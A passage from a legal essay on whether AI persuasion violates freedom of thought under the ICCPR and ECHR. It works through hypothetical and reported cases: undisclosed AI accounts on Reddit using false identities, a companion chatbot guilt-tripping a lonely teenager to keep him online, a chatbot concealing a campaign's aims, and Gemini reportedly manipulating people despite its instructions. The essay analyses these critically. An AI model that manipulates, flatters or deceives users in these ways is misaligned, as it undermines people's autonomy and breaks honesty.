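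| Frequent or prolonged | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hard to leave | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| **Result under case law** | No violation | No violation | No violation | No violation | Violation, probably of freedom of expression |
| **Result under Shaheed's factors** | No violation | Probable violation | Possible violation | Violation | Violation |
| **Result under Keese and Leiser's test** | No violation | Usually no violation | No violation | Probable violation | Violation |

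### The campaign chatbot

Unequal knowledge is the only ground for objecting to the campaign chatbot, which can produce facts faster than anyone can check them. But Minos Kokkinakis also knew far more scripture than the woman he visited, and the European Court of Human Rights still held that Greece was wrong to punish him. Accurate argument from an identified source is also clearly the kind of intellectual persuasion that the ICCPR's drafters meant to allow.

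*Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* (Mitchell and Douglas, 2024) argues that even rational persuasion can be a pro tanto wrong (one that other considerations may outweigh), because it can share some of the features that make manipulation and paternalism wrong. It adds that online platforms make this more likely. This may be correct as ethics, but Article 18 protects freedom of thought absolutely, so it does not cover wrongs that can be outweighed.

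The result would be reversed if a prison installed the same chatbot in its cells and offered early parole to inmates who came to agree with it. *Kang* would then apply, however accurate the facts. Removing the label instead probably wouldn't be enough. That case would resemble the sugar-tax conversation, where consent and concealment count against the campaign, but the influence lasted twenty minutes and concerned an opinion that is unlikely to meet Keese and Leiser's threshold.

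### The undisclosed accounts

The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit probably violated freedom of thought under Shaheed's factors, unless a judge requires proof of harm. The forum's users had agreed to hear from strangers, but not from software that had profiled them. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* quotes the researchers' statement that users never raised concerns about AI having written the comments.

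Keese and Leiser's test would usually give the opposite result, because a comment or two about school uniforms doesn't affect anyone's thinking in a "sufficiently global manner". Elections may be different, because Shaheed reports that the European Court has said "thoughts" could include an intention to vote for a particular party. The right would then cover a voting intention even if it isn't part of a wider creed, but this doesn't settle which ways of influencing a vote it forbids.

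Under present case law the users would lose, because they could scroll past the comments. But they would have unusually good evidence of causation. The Decoder reports a success rate of 18 per cent for the personalized comments, and each success meant that a user had publicly said that a particular comment changed their view.

If each account had disclosed in its profile that it was an AI and had read the user's old posts, it would probably not have violated freedom of thought under Shaheed's factors. To violate it under Keese and Leiser's test, an account would have to do something much more serious, such as spending months persuading one user to leave her religion.

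### The writing assistant

A woman who uses the writing assistant has asked for help with wording, not with deciding what she thinks about rent control. She can reject any suggestion, but in the experiments even people who rejected the suggestions shifted their views. Under Shaheed's list, consent, concealment and unequal power all support her claim, and only harm is in doubt. A court would still probably reject the claim because she consciously read every word, and under *Waller* a message that is consciously read is not subliminal.

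*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about consent. In the study, 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Using AI distorted how readers saw the writers, for example by making them seem more opinionated. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text when they knew about the distortions.

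A supplier could argue from this that people accept some distortion in return for better prose, but agreeing to send a paragraph that overstates your opinion is different from agreeing to have your opinion changed. The paragraph's readers haven't agreed to any distortion, and Röttger and colleagues found that AI writing persuaded readers more when it contained more distortion.

Under Keese and Leiser's test, the claim fails because of its subject. An assistant that for years slanted everything a person wrote about politics, religion and their own life would be much more likely to meet the test, since it could affect how they form opinions in general. So far there is little evidence that hidden influence builds up in this way. Velez and colleagues found only a tiny effect after eight weeks, though they tested a single topic.

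### The companion chatbot

The boy can see that the chatbot is making him feel guilty, but not that the company profits when he stays or that it may have trained the chatbot to keep him there. This probably satisfies Keese and Leiser's first element, concealment. He is also young, lonely and at an informational disadvantage. Shaheed cites reports that Facebook could identify when children felt "worthless". This company doesn't have to infer how the boy feels, because he tells its chatbot.

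The company could object that it changed how long he stayed online, not what he thought. That is fair for a delay of a minute or two, which is what De Freitas and colleagues measured in adults. Over seven months, though, the pleas work by making him believe that the chatbot suffers when he leaves, that he is responsible for it, and perhaps that his friends don't need him as much. Those beliefs affect how he spends his evenings and whom he sees, which are plausibly core aspects of how he runs his life.

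*Untouched minds in a tangled web* (2025), an article on digital propaganda, offers another way to reach the same result by comparing freedom of thought with Article 3 of the ECHR, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. That right is also absolute, but the European Court applies it only when ill-treatment reaches a minimum level of severity, which depends on factors such as its duration, its effects, and the victim's age and health. A similar threshold for freedom of thought would exclude a single guilt-inducing message but might well cover seven months of such messages aimed at a lonely child.

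His case is much weaker under present case law. Nobody used force or intimidation, and he could have switched off his phone. His best precedent is *Larissis*, because the chatbot's influence over him also comes from a relationship. But the officers formally outranked the airmen, and a court would probably prefer to treat the boy's case as one of product liability or child protection. If the pleas had lasted for one evening instead of seven months, he would probably lose under Keese and Leiser's test too.

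### The state model

*AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024) describes a partial real-world example. According to media reports, ERNIE, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, avoided criticising Chinese policies but readily criticised other countries. Chinese rules require AI systems to uphold "core socialist values", so users could not avoid those values by switching to another domestic chatbot.

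Of the five cases, this one has the most support in existing law. General Comment 22 says that an official ideology must not impair the freedoms in Article 18. Doughty Street Chambers, a group of London barristers, describes the right as including freedom from indoctrination, and O'Callaghan and Shiner include indoctrination in their list of minimum prohibitions. All of Shaheed's factors point at least partly towards a violation. The government may be open about promoting its doctrine, but people can't see what the model leaves out.

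However, indoctrination cases usually involve confinement. Kang was in prison, and Shaheed's examples include Ethiopian "rehabilitation camps" and the detention of Uighurs in Xinjiang. He also mentions claims that China indoctrinates religious minorities during compulsory "home stays", which are closer to the state model because they reach people at home.

A complaint to the Human Rights Committee would therefore probably succeed under a right other than freedom of thought. In *Toktakunov v. Kyrgyzstan*, the Committee recognised a right of access to information held by the state, and it tends to decide complaints about freedom of thought under other rights. It would have more reason to decide the complaint under Article 18 if the government penalised people who rejected the doctrine.

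The result would be the opposite if people could use foreign models and independent newspapers just as easily and safely. The government would then be one persuader among many, like a health ministry running a campaign.

### Does a label cure manipulation?

The campaign chatbot passes the tests largely because of its label. In experiments so far, a label's effect depends on what it discloses.

Telling people that AI wrote a message makes almost no difference to how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and the labels had no significant effect.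 The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages first, so the experiment can't show whether a label helps people resist false claims.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested AI labels in conversations with a chatbot they had instructed to persuade people with facts and to hide that goal. Among 1,500 UK adults, the chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. At least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added little to what they already knew.

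A third group also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would take and the order to conceal its aim. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points. These participants argued back more and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign. The researchers presented every conversation as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", so mentioning a campaign may not have the same effect as revealing the chatbot's instructions.

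Even a general warning can make AI less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that AI can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in political attitudes by 48%, and also telling people which side the AI would take made no significant difference.

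Other disclosures have failed. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book with help from a chatbot that secretly promoted a random fifth of the titles, and 61.2% of them chose a promoted book. When the researchers warned people and marked those titles "Sponsored", 55.5% still did, and the difference was not statistically significant.

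Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. People trusted the chatbot less when a banner warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. But the warning did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship.

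If manipulation is wrong because it is concealed, a label fixes the problem even when people are persuaded just as much. That seems right for the campaign chatbot, because a driver who knows that a campaign wants her support and is still convinced by its facts about traffic has made up her own mind. But a label doesn't seem to fix flattery. People who saw the warning rated the chatbot lower but kept the good opinion of themselves that it had encouraged, so knowing about the influence gave them little control over it.

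A court could therefore ask whether a disclosure gave people information they could use to resist. The best sign that it did is that they argue back, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants did. Ending up unpersuaded is a weaker sign, since some of those participants may have rejected good arguments because they disliked the campaign. Disclosure may also lose its effect as people get used to it, and a dishonest campaign can misstate its purpose.

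These results strengthen the sugar-tax voter's case. On average, the UK chatbot was twice as persuasive when people couldn't see its instructions, so the campaign group's secrecy may have influenced her more than its use of her father's diabetes.

### False claims that sound sincere

Neither Shaheed's list nor Keese and Leiser's test mentions falsehood. General Comment 34 says the ICCPR does not permit a general ban on expressing erroneous opinions. If every false statement interfered with an absolute right, a neighbour who gave someone the wrong by-election date would violate it.

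Falsehood should count when it stops people from judging a claim properly. Readers cannot check an invented account of being raped as they could, in principle, check an invented crime statistic, and they give the account weight because they think the writer lived through it. The false identities on Reddit were therefore a more serious interference than a factual mistake in a comment would have been. Falsehood is also more serious under the state model, because people have few other sources to check it against.

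Chatbots complicate this because they can state falsehoods without anyone having decided to lie. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that making chatbots more persuasive tends to make them less accurate. A campaign that used a chatbot without knowing this would have made a mistake, though perhaps a negligent one. If it knew and used the chatbot anyway, its conduct would fit Klenk's definition of manipulation as careless influence. Even so, a few wrong figures about a bypass in one conversation would not meet Keese and Leiser's threshold.

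### Influence that nobody intended

A developer can train a chatbot on users' approval, or on how long they keep talking, without telling it to flatter them or make them feel guilty. If flattery and guilt get better scores, the chatbot may learn to use them. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, so by their definition it is doubtful whether anyone has manipulated the user.

Cheong proposes a definition that doesn't require intention. It covers subtle, covert influence by an AI system on a person's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without their full awareness. Cheong argues that data providers, developers and companies that adapt a model all shape its behaviour, so there may be no single person whose intention explains the result, but that the effect on the user is the same whether or not anyone intended it.

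The definition is too broad to serve as a test for an absolute right. It covers slight changes in thinking, and biases that a model picked up from its training data, so a chatbot that made someone a little more inclined to think of nurses as women could qualify. It is also too narrow in one respect, because Cheong excludes cases where people use AI-generated content to deceive others, so the definition would probably leave out the undisclosed accounts.

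The case law is divided on whether intention matters. The families in the Judas Priest case lost partly because they couldn't prove that anyone had planted the words on purpose. In *Larissis*, the court found it justified to punish the officers for pressure they had not consciously applied. Keese and Leiser's elements don't include intention, and Shaheed mentions it only as one way of showing harm.

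The better approach is to look at what the company knew and when. It may not have foreseen that training on conversation length would produce guilt trips. But once its own records show that the chatbot pleads with children who try to leave, leaving it unchanged is a decision. The companion app Flourish produced no manipulative farewells in De Freitas and colleagues' audit, so a company can't easily claim that they are unavoidable. A claimant could then rely on test results and internal reports, without having to find an employee who wanted to manipulate anyone.

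### Ten million small shifts

In all five cases, the answer depends on what happened to the individual, but some of the most serious effects of AI persuasion may not be visible at that level.

Suppose ten million people each talk to a campaign's chatbot before an election. Their preferences lie on a scale from 0 to 100, and they vote for candidate A if they are below 50 and candidate B if they are above it. The chatbot moves everyone 2.5 points towards B, which is about what Lin and colleagues found for some American voters. The only people who change their vote are those who started between 47.5 and 50. If the voters are spread evenly along the scale, that is 2.5% of them:

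$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.025 = 250{,}000$$

Each of these people takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so B gains 500,000 votes relative to A. In an election with 30 million votes, that would overturn any lead of less than about 1.7 percentage points.

The effect could easily be smaller. Polarized electorates have fewer people near the middle, and if only 1% of the ten million were in the critical range, B would gain 200,000 votes. If voters were evenly spread but the conversations took place a month earlier and only a third of the shift lasted, B would gain about 167,000. A rival's chatbot might cancel out the rest. But many elections are decided by fewer than 167,000 votes.

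An individual right is poorly suited to this harm. At least 9.75 million of the ten million vote as they would have anyway. The people who switched moved no further than everyone else but started near the middle, so a court can't identify them by how strongly the chatbot affected them. None of them has suffered enough to meet Keese and Leiser's threshold or a severity test like the one for Article 3. The main losers are candidate A and A's supporters, some of whom never spoke to the chatbot.

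Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because if moving someone by 2.5 points violated an absolute right, an effective leaflet would violate it too. If a shift of that size is lawful, so are ten million of them, because Article 18 has no provision for adding lawful acts together into an unlawful one.

Defenders of the right have several replies. *Untouched minds in a tangled web* focuses on harm to individuals rather than to society, on the view that protecting each person's mental autonomy also helps protect society. This reply works when the individual harms are serious enough to support a legal claim, but in this example they are not.

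A stronger reply is that the violation depends on how the campaign treated each person, not on how much it changed their views. If a government secretly opened ten million letters, it would wrong every sender, including those who had written nothing of interest. Likewise, a campaign that used a hidden technique on ten million voters might wrong all of them, whether or not they changed their votes. *Kang* and the Spanish ruling on political data both support this, since neither required proof that anyone's mind had changed. But the Spanish ruling rested on data protection, a qualified right, and *Kang* involved years of pressure on one man.

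This reply also works only if the technique was improper in the first place. If ten million people talked to the labelled chatbot, knew what it was for and found its facts convincing, the campaign wronged none of them, even if the conversations decided the election. A complaint about that result would be about one side's greater power to reach and persuade voters, much like one about unequal campaign spending. Article 25 of the ICCPR, on voting and public affairs, is better suited to such complaints because it allows reasonable limits on campaign spending.

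## Can a company violate the right, or only a state?

In international law, only a state can violate the right to freedom of thought, because only states are parties to the treaties. The group that paid for the sugar-tax chatbot has no obligations under the ICCPR or the ECHR, and neither does the company that built the underlying model. Someone with a complaint against either has to argue that her government should have protected her. Lawyers have won cases this way under other rights, and under the religious part of Article 9 of the ECHR, but this argument holds the government to a less strict standard than an absolute ban.

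### Protection against private parties

Article 2 of the ICCPR requires each state "to respect and to ensure" the rights in the treaty. Respecting a right means not violating it. In General Comment 31 (2004), the Human Rights Committee said that ensuring rights also requires states to protect people against private persons and companies, and that states may breach the treaty if they fail to take appropriate steps. The Committee also said that the treaty does not bind private parties directly, but some national courts do apply such rights directly to them, as in the Colombian and Chilean rulings.

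Shaheed sometimes writes as if private groups could violate the right themselves. His examples include reports that kidnappers in Pakistan have forced members of religious minorities, especially Hindu girls, to convert to Islam. Kidnapping is a crime and the police can look for these girls, so the state's duty to them is easy to identify. The duty is harder to identify when a chatbot has misled someone about its purpose and no law forbids that.

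Article 1 of the ECHR obliges states to "secure" the rights in the Convention, and the European Court of Human Rights has developed this into a doctrine of positive obligations. The Court reasons that the Convention must guarantee rights that are "practical and effective", a principle from a 1979 Irish case that Benziger discusses. For example, a right to hold beliefs would be of little use if the police stood by while a mob beat the believers.

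In 1999, a group of Orthodox extremists attacked a meeting of Jehovah's Witnesses in Tbilisi, Georgia, and the police did almost nothing. In *Members of the Gldani Congregation v. Georgia* (2007), the Court held that Georgia had violated Article 9 by failing to protect the congregation, although the attackers were private citizens. *Eweida* applied the same doctrine in a case involving a private company. British Airways had stopped a check-in worker from visibly wearing a cross, and the Court found that the United Kingdom had not sufficiently protected her freedom to manifest her religion.

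Both cases show that Article 9 can cover private conduct, including a business decision, though neither was about changing anyone's mind. A claimant doesn't need the doctrine if the persuader was acting for the government. If a health ministry had commissioned the sugar-tax chatbot from a private firm, the voter could complain about the ministry's own conduct.

### From an absolute ban to reasonable protection

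Article 3, the ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, is the best guide to how the Court would treat private interference with an absolute right. A police officer who tortures a suspect violates Article 3 whatever the reason. But when one private person ill-treats another, the Court asks whether the authorities took reasonable steps to prevent it. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about the right to life, the Court asked whether the police knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to an identified person, and said that positive obligations must not place an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities.

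The defences available to a government therefore depend on who runs the chatbot. A ministry whose chatbot interferes with the voter's freedom of thought cannot justify this by the health benefits of the tax. If a campaign group's chatbot does the same thing, the government can argue that it had limited resources, that the technology was new, and that the group had a right to freedom of expression.

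A stricter duty would be unworkable, although this one seems too weak for an absolute right. To guarantee that nobody ever manipulated anyone else, a state would have to monitor every conversation, which would be a far worse intrusion. But the weaker duty means that freedom of thought may protect claimants like the voter against a private persuader little better than the qualified right to private life in Article 8 does.

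The ban would still limit what a state may permit by law. In *A. v. United Kingdom* (1998), a jury had acquitted a man who repeatedly beat his nine-year-old stepson with a garden cane and argued that this was reasonable punishment. The Court held that English law had failed to protect the boy adequately. By analogy, a state could struggle to defend a statute that excused serious manipulation whenever the manipulator meant well.

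### The sugar-tax voter applies to Strasbourg

Suppose the voter lives in a country that has ratified the ECHR and later learns who was behind the chatbot. If she applies to the European Court of Human Rights, she must name the state as respondent, because the Court would reject an application against the campaign group or the developer.

She must also claim to be a victim. Under Article 34, the Court does not hear complaints on behalf of the general public, so objecting to AI persuasion as such would not be enough. She had the conversation herself and can produce the transcript, which puts her in a better position than people who only suspect that something similar happened to them. Those people could cite *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), in which the Court let a man challenge a system of secret surveillance without proving that anyone had listened to his calls. The Court would have to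 extend that reasoning from state surveillance to private persuasion.

Next, Article 35 requires her to exhaust domestic remedies that are available and offer a reasonable prospect of success. She might complain to the data protection authority about the use of her father's diabetes and sue the campaign group for deceiving her. She has to raise freedom of thought in the national courts, at least in substance, and apply to Strasbourg within four months of the final decision. If a national court acknowledges the violation and compensates her adequately, she is no longer a victim and her application ends. If it dismisses her claim because national law doesn't cover hidden persuasion, she has better evidence that the state failed to protect her. Her case can therefore reach Strasbourg only if she doesn't get adequate redress at home, possibly after years of legal costs.

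Even then, the Court might decide the case without discussing freedom of thought. Benziger describes *Angeleni v. Sweden* (1986), in which atheist parents argued that religious instruction at school would draw their child into "the Christian way of thinking". The parents relied on freedom of thought as well as freedom of conscience and religion. The European Commission of Human Rights, which screened applications until the late 1990s, considered only freedom of religion.

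If the Court did consider freedom of thought, it would have to decide whether an opinion about a soft drinks tax counts as a thought. The threshold from *Campbell and Cosans* is against her. Her best authority is *Salonen v. Finland* (1997), which Benziger believes other writers have overlooked. A Finnish couple complained that officials had refused to register the name they chose for their child. The Commission rejected the complaint but accepted that the parents' wish was a thought under Article 9, because the concept of thought is so comprehensive. Benziger argues that requiring a thought to be cogent or serious would make no sense, since beliefs and opinions grow from thoughts. That reading is sensible, but *Salonen* is a single decision by a body that no longer exists, and Benziger found no later decision that follows it.

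### Proving that the chatbot changed her mind

The transcript may show the voter opposing the tax in the second minute and supporting it in the twentieth. Few claimants have had such a precise record of a change of mind. But the transcript doesn't show whether the change lasted, whether she was just being polite to the chatbot, or whether she would have come to support the tax without the conversation.

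A test on volunteers could help with that last point. Suppose 20% of the tax's opponents come to support it after talking to the chatbot, compared with 5% of a group who talk to a chatbot about gardening. Some of the 20% would have changed their minds anyway, so the probability that the conversation made the difference for a typical convert is at least

$$\frac{0.20-0.05}{0.20} = 0.75$$

It could be higher, because the chatbot may also have put off some people who would otherwise have changed their minds. A national court that decides civil claims on the balance of probabilities could accept 75%. But if the tax had been in the news and 12% of the gardening group had also changed their minds, the minimum would fall to 40%, and the experiment would not prove her case by itself. The calculation also assumes that she resembles the volunteers, which the campaign's lawyers would dispute.

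The European Court says it requires proof "beyond reasonable doubt", but it accepts strong inferences from the facts. It sometimes makes a government disprove an allegation when only the government has the relevant information, as when a healthy prisoner is injured in custody. Here, the developer and the campaign group have the test results and instructions, so the claimant would need a national court to order them to hand over the documents.

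She could try to avoid the problem by arguing that the attempt was enough, as it was in *Kang*, but she would still have to connect the attempt to something the state failed to do. The Court is fairly generous on this point. In *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014), about a teacher's sexual abuse of a pupil in the 1970s, it held that the victim did not have to show that the abuse would not have happened "but for" the state's failure. It was enough that the state had failed to take reasonable measures that had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm.

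Under that test, it matters which measure she says was missing. A law requiring the chatbot to identify itself as AI would not have helped her, because she already knew it was AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests that a law requiring the campaign to reveal the chatbot's instructions might have helped.

### Did the state do enough?

The application would probably fail here, if it had not already failed on the meaning of "thought". The government would point to its data protection, consumer and election laws, and to the regulators who enforce them. The Court usually leaves states a wide choice of means when a subject is new and European countries deal with it differently. It would also have to consider the campaign's freedom of expression. Even if the judges found that the voter had a fair complaint about the campaign group, they could still conclude that her government had acted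 reasonably.

The lonely fifteen-year-old whose companion chatbot pleads with him every night has a better case. Children need more protection, the harm is serious, and after well-publicised lawsuits over chatbots and teenage suicide, a government could hardly claim it was unaware of the risk. If the government had done nothing, he might win. But the Court could decide his case under Article 8 without mentioning freedom of thought.

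If the voter won, the Court could declare a violation and order the state to pay her compensation and costs. For someone who lost no money, the sum would be modest, and the judges sometimes hold that the declaration is enough. They could not fine the campaign group or order the developer to retrain its model. No court can restore her old opinion, but she now knows who was behind the chatbot and can reconsider. If she still supports the tax, it is hard to say what compensation would be for. A change in the law would be more valuable, since a state that loses has to take steps to prevent similar violations.

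### Wodajo and strategic litigation

Lawyers use strategic litigation to seek that kind of result, choosing a case for its effect on the law as well as on the client. Kebene Wodajo (2025), in *Realising the Societal Dimensions of the Right to Freedom of Thought*, connects this method with a broader idea of what the right protects. Wodajo takes a relational view of thought, in which all four of Shaheed's attributes have a societal as well as an individual dimension. Wodajo justifies the societal dimension by the need for a critical, reflective, self-determined and democratic society, and for social harmony.

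A societal dimension would suit cases like that of the ten million voters, but it would also make the right easier to turn against individuals. Governments often cite social harmony as a reason for silencing people, so a court that used social harmony to interpret freedom of thought would need to be careful not to let the right restrict dissent.

There is little case law to build on. In Digital Freedom Fund's *Inside Your Head*, the human rights lawyer Susie Alegre recalls finding "almost nothing" when she looked for cases and academic analysis on freedom of thought in the digital age. With a grant from the fund, she studied in 2019 and 2020 how the right could strengthen digital rights lawsuits. Adding a freedom of thought argument to a privacy or data protection claim seems more promising than relying on that argument alone, because the claim can succeed even if the judges ignore it.

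Collective claims could also share the cost of gathering evidence. *Towards Collective Redress for Data Harms under the GDPR* argues for considering them where unlawful data processing is central to a company's business, because the resulting harms are difficult to detect and remedy one person at a time. The same is true of hidden persuasion. An association with many members might be able to fund an experiment with thousands of volunteers, which a single voter could not afford. Evidence from such an experiment also suits a collective claim better than an individual one, since it can show that a chatbot changed about 15 minds in every hundred without identifying whose.

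In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights rejected four older women's claims about climate change because they were not affected severely enough as individuals, but it let their association sue and found a violation of Article 8. Lawyers for a group of voters would certainly cite this one exception, but the Court justified it by the special features of climate change, including its effects on future generations. An association would also still have to identify a rule that the persuasion broke, because lawful persuasion doesn't become manipulation when there are more claimants.

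### What companies are asked to do, and what they promise

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set out a duty for states to protect human rights, a responsibility for companies to respect them, and a role for both in providing a remedy when people's rights are harmed. Companies should carry out "due diligence" under the principles, which means looking for harm that their activities might cause, acting on what they find, checking whether their response worked and reporting on it. By their own terms, the principles create no new obligations in international law.

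A company's responsibility extends to harm linked to its products through business partners. The developer of the sugar-tax chatbot's model therefore couldn't excuse itself by saying that a customer wrote the instructions. Shaheed applies this principle to freedom of thought, recommending that technology companies consider how their products might violate the right, including when third parties use them, and adopt alternatives that comply better with human rights. He also wants them to publish regular transparency reports and make independent research possible. Independent research would help a claimant most, because claimants otherwise have to guess what a company's own tests found.

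Some developers have written their own rules for how their models should treat people. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, one of which is human agency and another honesty and transparency. Under the spec, models should serve what people value, within boundaries that OpenAI sets, and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. This is difficult when the person giving the instructions is not the person in the conversation. The campaign group wanted a persuasive chatbot, but the voter would probably have wanted to know who was paying for it.

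Anthropic's constitution for its general-access Claude models, published in January 2026, has a more explicit rule against manipulation. Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, and should appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It is a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Under these rules, mentioning the father's diabetes might be acceptable, because the illness is real and relevant to a sugar tax. Hiding the campaign's role would be much harder to defend, because the arrangement depended on the voter not knowing about it.

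Neither document imposes a legal duty. The companies wrote the rules, interpret them and can change them, and a user cannot enforce them as human rights. Models also don't always follow written rules. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini sometimes used manipulative tactics even when its instructions ruled out deception. A published promise could still help a claimant, because it shows that the company recognised the danger and thought it could do something about it. That makes it harder for the company to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

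### ODIHR's advice and the danger of state control

The most detailed advice to governments is *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief on freedom of thought and AI from ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The brief does not bind the OSCE's member governments. The office argues that private companies have largely shaped these technologies outside democratic oversight, and that states have a positive duty to create an environment in which people can think freely.

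ODIHR recommends that governments pass human rights-based laws on AI and make human rights impact assessments standard practice. These should treat freedom of thought both as a separate right and in connection with privacy and expression. ODIHR also recommends that governments collect data on how AI systems affect human rights, teach critical thinking, train the people who build and buy AI, protect independent media, and hold public debates whose results influence policy. If governments followed this advice, a future claimant would have more evidence, and a state that ignored it would find it harder to show that it had acted reasonably.

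The brief also includes a proposal by Alegre and Aaron Shull for a new legal test, which they want the Human Rights Committee to adopt in a general comment. Besides concealment and unequal power, which are already on Shaheed's list, their test would consider:

- the scale of the practice, and how intense and prolonged people's exposure to it is
- whether people can understand its effect
- whether its design bypasses rational faculties, or targets particular biases and weaknesses, especially by using inside knowledge from data
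- whether people can say no in practice

The last factor fits the case law on targets who could not leave. Scale is the boldest addition, because it lets a court consider the ten million voters together. But scale could count against any successful campaign, so it makes more sense as a reason for stricter regulation than as a sign that someone has violated an individual's right.

Some campaigners want states to go much further. Amnesty International's *Unlawful by design* (2026) calls for a ban on standalone generative AI systems built on unlawful web scraping, partly because they threaten freedom of thought. Its main objection is that collecting the training data invades privacy on a mass scale. The ban would not cover a chatbot trained only on licensed text, which could be just as persuasive.

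The more a state must do to protect free thought, the more it has to decide what free thought requires. Shaheed's report therefore warns of authoritarian control over channels of communication as well as propaganda. A ministry could, for example, license only chatbots it considered good for independent thinking and refuse any that criticised the government. It would then be building the state model in the name of freedom of thought, even though that model violates the right.

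Some protective measures carry less of this risk than others. A rule that campaigns must reveal a chatbot's instructions applies to all sides and doesn't require an official to judge their arguments. Independent media give people other sources to check against, including when the information comes from the government. A duty to promote "healthy" thinking or remove misleading opinions has neither safeguard. Shaheed also notes that states already have positive obligations under other rights, such as giving people access to information, that could do much for freedom of thought. Governments can meet those obligations without defining an ideal environment for thinking.

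## Can the right stay absolute when it limits speech?

A government that protects people's thoughts from private persuaders usually has to restrict what the persuaders say. The restriction can be mild, such as making a campaign reveal its chatbot's instructions, or severe, such as banning the chatbot. A court can weigh the listener's interests against the speaker's if both rights are qualified, but not if one of them is absolute.

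### Why the two rights conflict

Written out as an argument, the problem looks like this:

1. Freedom of thought is an absolute right, so nothing can justify interfering with it.
2. Persuasion is speech, which freedom of expression protects only as a qualified right.
3. Much persuasion interferes with the listener's freedom of thought.
4. When an absolute right conflicts with a qualified one, the absolute right prevails.
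5. Therefore, freedom of thought defeats freedom of expression every time someone uses persuasion of this kind.

O'Callaghan and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the right's absolute status, and they warn that enforcing the right could have a chilling effect on expression. A charity that can't tell whether a moving appeal counts as manipulation may decide not to send it, even if a court would have allowed it.

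They add that limiting speech could damage thought too, because people need free expression to think. The Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that a child's thinking begins as conversation with adults and only later becomes silent inner speech. On this view, adults who talk through a problem sometimes form their thoughts as they speak. A law that silenced a persuader could then interfere with the thinking of everyone who would have argued back, so both sides of the case could invoke the absolute right.

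Freedom of thought and freedom of expression conflict less in treaty law than the argument implies. A health ministry cannot claim freedom of expression before the European Court of Human Rights, because the European Convention protects people and private bodies against the state. If the persuader is private, the state only has to take reasonable steps to protect the listener, which leaves room for the persuader's freedom of expression. The two rights conflict directly in countries whose courts enforce freedom of thought against private parties, and when a government censors someone and claims that the listeners' absolute right required it.

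### A high threshold

One way to keep the right absolute is to hold that much persuasion does not interfere with thought. Keese and Leiser require a "sufficiently global" effect on mental autonomy, which excludes most advertising and campaigning. Other scholars disagree about whether to limit the kinds of thought the right covers or the kinds of interference it prohibits.

Ligthart (2025), in *What is thought, or what should it be?*, argues that the right mainly protects thoughts with a major impact on how a person lives. These probably include political and philosophical ideas, but not a preference for tea over coffee. Ligthart relies partly on the European Court's requirement that views be cogent, serious, cohesive and important.

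Bublitz objects that the Court developed this requirement for outward conduct. A pacifist who refuses military service is asking for an exemption from a rule that binds everyone else, so judges have reason to be strict about which beliefs qualify. Someone who keeps a thought private isn't asking for an exemption. Ligthart replies that Article 9 doesn't cover the expression of thought, so when the Court applies the requirement to "freedom of thought", it must mean inner thought. Bublitz prefers to define thought broadly and require that the interference be serious, judged mainly by how intrusive the method is.

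Ligthart has the better reading of the Court's words, but Bublitz's approach deals better with speech. Protecting only important beliefs would keep soft drink advertisements out of court. But sermons and election speeches are attempts to change important beliefs, and courts protect religious and political speech more strongly than advertising. If only the importance of the belief mattered, Minos Kokkinakis's doorstep Bible reading would interfere with thought more seriously than a subliminal advertisement for tea. A workable threshold therefore has to depend at least partly on how the persuader exerts influence.

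Bublitz proposes asking whether an influence respects the listener as a rational thinker, and whether the persuader is exercising an important right that implies some permission to affect other people's thoughts. The second test gives a sensible result in Kokkinakis. But it makes freedom of expression part of the definition of an interference, so the scope of the absolute right depends on a qualified one.

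Any threshold brings back some weighing. Ligthart supports developing one but observes that the existing threshold for inhuman treatment under Article 3 is relative, because it depends on all the circumstances of the case. A judge applying a similar threshold to freedom of thought could not say that a campaign's health benefits justified manipulating people, but could find that, in context, the manipulation wasn't serious enough to count. This might give the same result as weighing the interests, while the judge would have to explain less than under a proportionality test. A threshold also doesn't remove the chilling effect, since a campaign would have to guess where a court would put it.

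### An absolute core with qualified protection around it

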